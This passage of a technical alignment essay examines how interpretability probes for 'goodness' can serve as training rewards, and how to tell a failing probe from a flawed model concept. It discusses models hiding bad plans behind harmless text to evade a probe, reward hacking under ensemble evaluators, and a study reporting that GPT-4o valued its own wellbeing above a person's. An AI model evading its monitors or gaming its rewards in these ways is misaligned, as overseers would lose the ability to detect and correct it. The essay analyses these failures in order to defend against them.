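Using many probes seemed to add little once retraining was an option. The ten probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, even though their examples came from the same dataset, which makes them much better checks on one another than probes with a similarity of 0.8 would be. But retraining a probe requires trustworthy labels for the new model's replies. A text classifier can supply these for toxicity, while nothing comparable exists for goodness.

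Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether the preference training removed toxic reasoning or only made the replies harmless while toxic representations remained, because high AUROCs are compatible with both.

### Rewards read on a frozen copy

A frozen copy deals with one half of the problem completely, because P(y) then depends only on the text. Changes inside the trained model, whether from drift or an agent's plan, can't alter the score of a given reply, so the model can raise its average score only by writing different replies.

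Prasad and colleagues used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Two monitoring probes find factual claims in the model's answers and flag those that look false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim in a separate context. Two other probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the result on the frozen copy. The original model also rates whether the text is legible and on topic, and the probe's score is multiplied by these ratings, which makes it harder to earn a reward with unnatural text.

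The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. This total has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections resolving the false claims they addressed.

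Only part of this is evidence about training on a probe, because the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no training. The 10 points do come from training, but as a side effect, since the reward applied to the corrections and not to the answers. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, another language model preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged.

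Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. If they did, developers could run the system without keeping two models in memory. The probes picked the best of 32 corrections, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the trained model's, and the success rates were essentially the same. Prasad and colleagues conclude that training preserved the probes' ranking. The comparison used one seed and is fairly coarse, because two rankings can differ a good deal and still put equally good corrections first. It also can't show what would have happened if the reward had come from the trained model's activations, because computing the reward from the frozen copy meant the model gained nothing by changing its own.

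Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for both the probes and the final evaluation. A model that learned to produce answers this grader accepts would look factual on both, although the researchers also audited the results by hand. They say their safeguard worked in this case because learning to be accurate was easier than evading the probe, but that more optimization might change that.

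All seven researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes using interpretability in training as central to the company's plans. It concedes that simply passing gradients through a probe makes the probe less effective without changing the underlying behaviour, but says the frozen-copy method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. Held-out probes use the same idea, which works only to the extent that the two sets miss different things. Independent teams would need to repeat the frozen-copy result, preferably with much longer training.

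For a goodness probe, the frozen copy has two further drawbacks. First, it reads only what the trained model wrote. If the model plans something bad but writes something harmless, the probe has only the harmless text to score, so the developer loses the main advantage of a probe, which is access to what the trained model itself represents. Second, the copy doesn't improve during training. A model that becomes much more capable may write plans whose harm the copy can't detect, and the probe will then score how those plans sound. Neither drawback matters much when a model is trained for only a few hundred steps to correct factual errors.

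### The signature of an adversarial failure

An adversarial failure typically affects only the probe that the model was trained on or had information about. That probe gives a good score while the model behaves badly, and readouts not used in training still detect the problem. Gradient descent produces the same pattern when it manipulates the metric, so a developer needs more evidence to tell whether the model itself is acting as an adversary.

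Drift should cause errors in a probe's readings regardless of what those errors conceal, whereas a model protecting a particular aim would have misleading scores mainly on plans that serve that aim, and ordinary scores on other bad acts. If the model is working against the probe, the errors may also depend on whether it knows about the probe. To test this, a developer could tell the model in some runs that a probe will score it, describe an irrelevant instrument at the same length in others, and compare how far scores and conduct diverge. The irrelevant description is necessary because any change of prompt can move a probe's readings. If the divergence is the same in both groups, that is only weak evidence against this explanation, since the model may have learned about the probe during training.

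An adversary can also corrupt the model's concept of goodness instead of the probe. For example, a company might flood the web with praise for its product, so that models trained on that text learn to represent the product as good. Every readout of the model then matches the probe, and the failure shows up only in a comparison with considered human judgment. Refitting the probe to the model's own evaluations would change nothing, because the probe already reads them correctly.

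When the model works against its probe, the failure is a probe gap, and it is almost no evidence about whether there is also a concept gap. A model can hide a bad plan while knowing exactly why the plan is bad. Byrnes makes a similar point in a comment under *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, that a system that routed around its detector would still have an accurate model of the facts, which the detector could no longer pick up. The connection between the system's beliefs and desires would be weak or missing. Such a model could have an excellent concept of goodness and not act on it, or it could have a poor one, and the evasion would look the same in both cases.

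A retrained probe narrows this down only a little. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on the new model, the activations still contain enough information to separate what the labellers call good from what they call bad. But that boundary comes from the labels, and the model's own boundary between good and bad might be different.

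## Which patterns point to the probe, to the concept, or to neither

A single bad output with a high score seldom shows what went wrong. A developer can learn more by increasing the optimization pressure in steps and watching which other measures keep rising with the score. If the model's own evaluation stops rising while the score climbs, the probe is probably at fault. If the evaluation rises too but people still reject the outputs, the fault is more likely in the concept.

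### Raising the pressure in steps

1. Freeze a copy of the model and read the probe only there. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a measure of what this avoids. While a model trained on a coding reward, the accuracy of a fixed probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but that of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from the fixed probe going out of date.
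2. Score a few thousand ordinary texts, have people judge a few hundred of them, and collect every other readout of the model's evaluation on the same texts. This supplies the shrinkage forecast and shows how well the readouts agree when nobody is optimizing.
3. Raise the pressure. For the same 200 prompts, keep the best of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 replies. Then search over inputs, and finally train a second copy with the score as its reward. At each level, keep a random candidate next to each winner.
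4. Collect the other readouts on everything kept, and have people judge it without knowing the scores. If judgments of the 200 winners scatter by about one unit, their average has a standard error of 0.07, so a departure of 0.3 from the forecast would stand out.
5. Edit the outputs that fail, one feature at a time, and score them again.

Each form of optimization pressure exposes different flaws. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimization through weights, selection and prompts, and shows that distance from the original model can't be used to rank them by risk. The risk depends largely on where the scoring defect lies. If the defect is in how the probe scores a text that the model writes once in a million replies, best-of-1,024 sampling will probably miss it, while an input search might find it immediately. Comparing the forms of pressure also helps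 to separate the kinds of failure, because selection can't produce causal Goodhart effects.

The readouts of the model's evaluation should also come from the frozen copy, because the probe is meant to read that copy's concept. Asking the trained copy the same questions shows whether training has changed the concept.

### Choosing independent readouts

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria that social scientists use to judge measures of things they can't observe directly. Measures of the same thing should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different things do (discriminant validity). Researchers can check both by measuring several properties with several methods, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026)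 does for personality questionnaires.

To check a goodness probe, a developer could measure both goodness and politeness in three ways, using a probe, a question to the model and a choice the model makes. Suppose the goodness probe correlates 0.8 with the politeness probe but only 0.5 with the model's choices of the better act. The goodness probe then has more in common with another probe than with another measure of goodness, so agreement between two probes would be little evidence that they measure the same concept.

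**Other probes** should differ in their labels, in the contrast used to fit them, and in their layer. Larger differences would be better still. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models generalized better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Separately pretrained models can't be used here, because a probe on another model reads that model's concept.

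When asking for a model's stated verdict, it is safer to ask which of two acts is better than to ask for a number. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Stated values can also differ from the values a model acts on. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the two matched only weakly in ten models and in 47 human participants.

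**Choices.** The model should receive each pair in both orders, with and without a no-preference option. The discussion of *Utility Engineering* below explains why.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model to translate activations into English. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training the two together rewards accurate rebuilding, and the rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, but their themes are usually right.

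Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurately rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, "a caring act that everyone welcomes" might be enough to rebuild the activation for a manipulative plan, if such plans usually appear in caring language.

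Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents in the description of a half-written couplet, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. One could change "beneficial" to "harmful" in the same way and see whether the verdict on an act changes. Šekrst and Geld would reply that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a prompt that called the act harmful.

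A description may also just restate the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model that saw only that text matched or beat the translation tools on a common set of tests. A developer should therefore run such a model as a control and count only what the tool adds. The tool's answers also need a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested such measures on models that answer questions about another model's activations. Scoring each candidate answer directly worked best when the possible answers could be listed in advance, as "good", "bad" and "neither" can. For free text, agreement among 20 sampled answers worked best.

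*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* uses human ratings as its main standard because models that judge other models may share their biases. But people's standards also change with the question. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), offering four options instead of two changed the values behind both people's and models' choices. In dilemmas about giving advice, both based their choices more often on wisdom and less often on respect. People and the model should therefore judge an act against the same alternatives.

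### From pattern to diagnosis

| What happens as the score rises | Likely diagnosis | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readouts and human judgment rise too, and fall short by about the forecast amount | Regressional: neither probe nor concept is unusually bad | 90% | The shortfall outgrows the forecast at the next level |
| The readouts stop rising and people agree with them, under selection alone | Extremal failure of the probe | 85% for coherent text, 50% for gibberish | The model favours the same outputs when it has to act on them |
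| The same, but only after training, while selection up to equal scores does no harm | Causal failure of the probe | 75% | A wider selection at those scores fails too |
| Only the probe used in training is misled, mainly on plans that serve one aim, and more so when the model knows about the probe | Adversarial failure of the probe | 60% | A copy trained on an unrelated reward shows the same errors |
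| The readouts rise with the score, but people reject the outputs on reflection | Concept gap | 70% | A new kind of readout is low, or people change their minds after checking the facts |
| The readouts rise with the score, and people remain divided | The human standard is unsettled there, as can happen at extremes | 60% | The division disappears once everyone has the same facts |
| The score matches human judgment, but the readouts don't | Two gaps that cancel: the probe follows its labels, not the model | 60% | The model's behaviour matches the score, so the readouts were wrong |
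| The readouts contradict one another | The model has several evaluations | 40% | The contradiction disappears when the questions change format |
| Everything agrees | Probe and concept are both sound in this range | 60% | Another form of pressure produces a disagreement |

The percentages are rough judgments and assume that the readouts passed the checks above. To measure them, one could train models to have known moral flaws and count how often the procedure finds the flaw. Concept gaps also differ in kind. If the model starts to overrate outputs only after training on the score, the cause is probably an intervention, such as the habit of adding false claims of consent. If selection alone finds overrated outputs, the concept was already flawed for those outputs.

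### Three invented outputs

The texts and numbers in this example are invented. It uses the same units as the earlier example with 16 texts, where one unit is the standard deviation of goodness among ordinary texts. In that example, the expected evaluation C is 5/6 of the score, and the expected goodness G is 2/3 of the score. For a single text, C is typically within about 0.5 of its expected value, and G within about 0.6.

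| Output | Score | Second probe | Stated verdict | Choices | People | Forecast for C | Forecast for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen parcel, in moral language | 6.0 | 1.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Forged letters in a care home | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 | −2.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Lift to the hospital | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

An input search finds a story in which a man keeps a parcel meant for his neighbour. The story calls this right, fair, just and morally good eleven times, and its probe score is higher than that of any ordinary text. The three other readouts average 0.1, so the probe gap is about 5.9 and the concept gap about 0.6. The model classifies the act as petty theft, but the probe has responded to the vocabulary.

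The developer can confirm this by editing the text. If deleting the moral words lowers the score to −0.2, and adding them to an account of a burglary raises its score by 5 points, the score depends at least partly on those words. Each version needs its own readouts because nearly all the effects Liga and colleagues measured were larger on moral prompts.

This is an extremal failure because no weights changed. If training on the score had spread the phrases, it would be a causal failure. The diagnosis would be wrong if the model acted as though the theft were acceptable, for instance by helping the man hide the parcel.

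In the **forged letters** case, a care home manager wants lonely residents to be content. Staff write them affectionate letters in the names of relatives who no longer visit, and a synthetic voice phones them every Sunday. The residents are happier and never find out. The score is high, and every other readout is close to its forecast. After discussion, people rate the plan −2.0, which is below the forecast for G by more than eight times the usual scatter. This suggests a concept gap of about 5.5, compared with a probe gap of 0.7.

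The developer should next check whether the model noticed the deception, by stating outright in the text that the letters are forged. If the verdict then drops sharply, the model had misunderstood the plan. If it drops only from 3.3 to 2.9, the model understands the plan but gives too little weight to honesty. Both are flaws in the evaluation, but they need different fixes. The developer should also ask the model to write one of the letters. If it refuses because the residents would be deceived, some evaluation that guides its behavior is lower than all the readouts, and much of the apparent concept gap is a probe gap.

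A woman drives her neighbour to a hospital appointment and waits three hours to bring him home. The probe scores this act 0.8 higher than people do, close to the gap of 0.7 that regression to the mean predicts. The act is good, the model represents it as good, and neither the probe nor the concept needs repair. Refitting the probe to lower this one score would mean fitting noise. An average gap of 1.1 across 200 such top-scoring acts would need another explanation, because chance would hardly ever produce it.

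### Consistent preferences that people would reject

The best-known evidence of a concept gap comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). The researchers described 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

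They then gave every outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more consistent the preferences are. Larger models fitted it better, and the largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. In larger models, linear probes on the activations also came close to the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities.

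Many people would reject what some of these utilities imply. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Its choices and activations agree with each other but conflict with human judgment, which is the pattern of a concept gap.

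Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the lives of people in the same 11 countries, but let it answer on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle, the hierarchy of countries returned. They concluded that the question format largely produced the answers. They also found that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

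Mazeika and colleagues tested their method for framing effects and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and long stretches of unrelated software logs. None of those tests offered a neutral answer. However, the researchers argue that a model without a preference tends to pick the same letter whatever order the options are in, which averages out to 50–50, so a forced choice can still show some indifference. The hierarchy therefore probably reflects a real preference, but perhaps a very slight one.

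A slight preference can produce a large exchange rate. The utility of saving N lives in country X was fitted as a·ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate depends on the difference in b divided by a, and a rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3a. Suppose each utility has a variance of 0.5 and the model is choosing between equal numbers of lives. At a ten-to-one rate, it would choose the favoured country 99% of the time if a is 1, but only 59% of the time if a is 0.1, which means it hardly responds to the number of lives. A large rate may therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers, which is also a moral flaw, but a different one from strongly favouring one country.

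A neutral answer may express real indifference, or it may be a polite reply that the model learned in training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, between 48% and 100% of their answers were neutral. A format that draws so many neutral answers could hide real preferences as easily as a forced choice exaggerates weak ones.

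Observing how models behave when something is at stake could help to decide. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that seven newer models have consistent preferences, using utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices. Then they gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best.

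Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since work done after plain encouragement to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. So the models' preferences among outcomes don't seem to motivate effort. But work for plainly harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed refusals. Some evaluation of harm does affect how the models work, although their finer rankings of countries and policies apparently don't.

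*Utility Engineering* therefore shows that a model can have orderly preferences that people would reject. It doesn't firmly establish that the model's concept of goodness is flawed, because the researchers asked the model what it would prefer, not what is good. The probes don't settle this either, because they were fitted to the forced choices and would reproduce any distortion in them.

### Searching for a concept without labels

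Human labels bias a probe towards the labellers' view, so it would be valuable to read out the model's concept without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to do this for truth. The method takes yes-or-no questions, adds "Yes" to one copy of each and "No" to the other, and looks for a direction along which the two copies' probabilities of being true add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Truth should behave like this, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

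Hänni generalized the idea in a forum post. One writes down the relations that a concept should satisfy and searches the model for features that fit. For goodness, they might include:

- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
- A 50% chance of x and a 50% chance of y is worth the average of the two.

The main problem, as Hänni points out, is that the expected value of any quantity satisfies these relations. An even gamble between winning $100 and nothing is worth $50 on average, so a feature for money would pass. Features for the number of people involved, or for how pleased the user will be, would pass too.

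Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the method for truth has the same weakness. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. It gives the "Yes" copy a probability of 1 and the "No" copy 0 if the property holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe fits perfectly without detecting truth.

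The proof doesn't show that a search will find such a probe, but the experiments suggest that a search often finds whatever is most prominent. With "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to prompts about film reviews, the methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether a review was positive, and often detected which word had been added instead. When the prompt said what someone called Alice thought of the review, the methods detected Alice's opinion.

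Newer methods have similar trouble. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including some that learn from easy labelled examples, and none worked reliably when another feature was more prominent than truth. On politicians' statements, most methods found political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. Combining methods helped only partly. Without labels, a method cannot find a concept that isn't prominent at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, and a label-free method did no better than guessing.

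Features such as sentiment, agreement and the general evaluation that models apply to every kind of norm compete strongly with goodness for prominence. A label-free direction that matches the goodness probe is therefore modest support at best, and one that doesn't match may just have found something else. The relations are more useful for testing an existing probe. If the probe compares acts in pairs and scores x above y, y above z and z above x, it can't be measuring a single scale of goodness, though passing this test proves little. A developer can also adapt Farquhar and colleagues' trick by adding "Alice thinks this was wrong" to a random half of the acts and checking whether the score tracks Alice's stated opinion.

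### Where the procedure can mislead

**The model's stated verdict can be less reliable than the probe.** Prasad and colleagues' probes chose better corrections than the model did when it graded them in words. If the probe's score is high and the model's stated verdict is low, the verdict may be wrong, and a developer who trusted it would discard a good probe. Evidence from behaviour and edited texts should count for more than the model's answer to a single question about goodness.

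**All the readouts may share an error.** Averaging them then removes only part of the error, as with the ten probes that shared labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the results of optimizing against a group of unbiased reward models approach the ideal as the group grows, and notes that this fails for errors the models share. Checking for disagreement doesn't help either, because it reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors common to all, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains.

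In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on mathematics with the combined judgments of several evaluators first became more accurate. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as happened with a single evaluator. The decline could be detected only by checking the model's answers against an answer key, which doesn't exist for goodness.

**People and the model may share an error.** Language models learn from human writing, so a prejudice common in that writing can shape the model, the labels and the judges alike. A goodness probe built in 1800 might have approved of child labour, and most judges of the time would have agreed. Asking other models helps little, because Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. When they tried to correct a model's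 preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, another language model played the citizens. Judges from different cultures share fewer assumptions, which makes a shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

**People may be wrong where the model is right.** Suppose a model gives a very high evaluation to a plan to change how farms stun fish, but the judges find the plan trivial. The table would suggest a concept gap. The developer should ask for the model's reasons and have people check the factual ones, such as how many fish are involved and whether they feel pain. If the judges then change their minds, their first judgment was wrong. If they accept the facts and still disagree, the dispute is moral, and the procedure can't resolve it. A persuasive model could also talk the judges into its own mistake, so it would be fairer to have someone argue the other side equally well.

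### Failures that no pattern can separate

Suppose the score is 4, every readout of the model's evaluation is also 4, and people's considered judgment is −2. Four different situations fit these numbers:

| Situation | C | G | Probe gap | Concept gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's concept is flawed | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Every readout repeats the probe's error | −2 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| People are mistaken | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
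| The readouts and people are both mistaken | −2 | 4 | 6 | −6 |

More measurements of the same kinds wouldn't help a developer choose between the situations. Each readout equals C plus an error, so the same readout is consistent with a higher C if the error is lower by the same amount. The same is true of human judgment and G. The developer needs some outside reason to believe that the errors are small, such as success on questions with known answers or behaviour that would make no sense if the errors were large.

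A failure of the probe can look like a failure of the concept if all the readouts share it. People won't notice a failure of the concept if they share it themselves.

Some kinds of failure at the same link are also indistinguishable. If a company's propaganda has taught a model to overrate a product, the readouts look the same as if the model had made an honest mistake about it, though the training data might show the difference. On the probe's side, the probe may miss bad plans because gradients changed the activations or because the model is hiding the plans. Even telling the model about the probe won't separate these cases if the model already knew about it.
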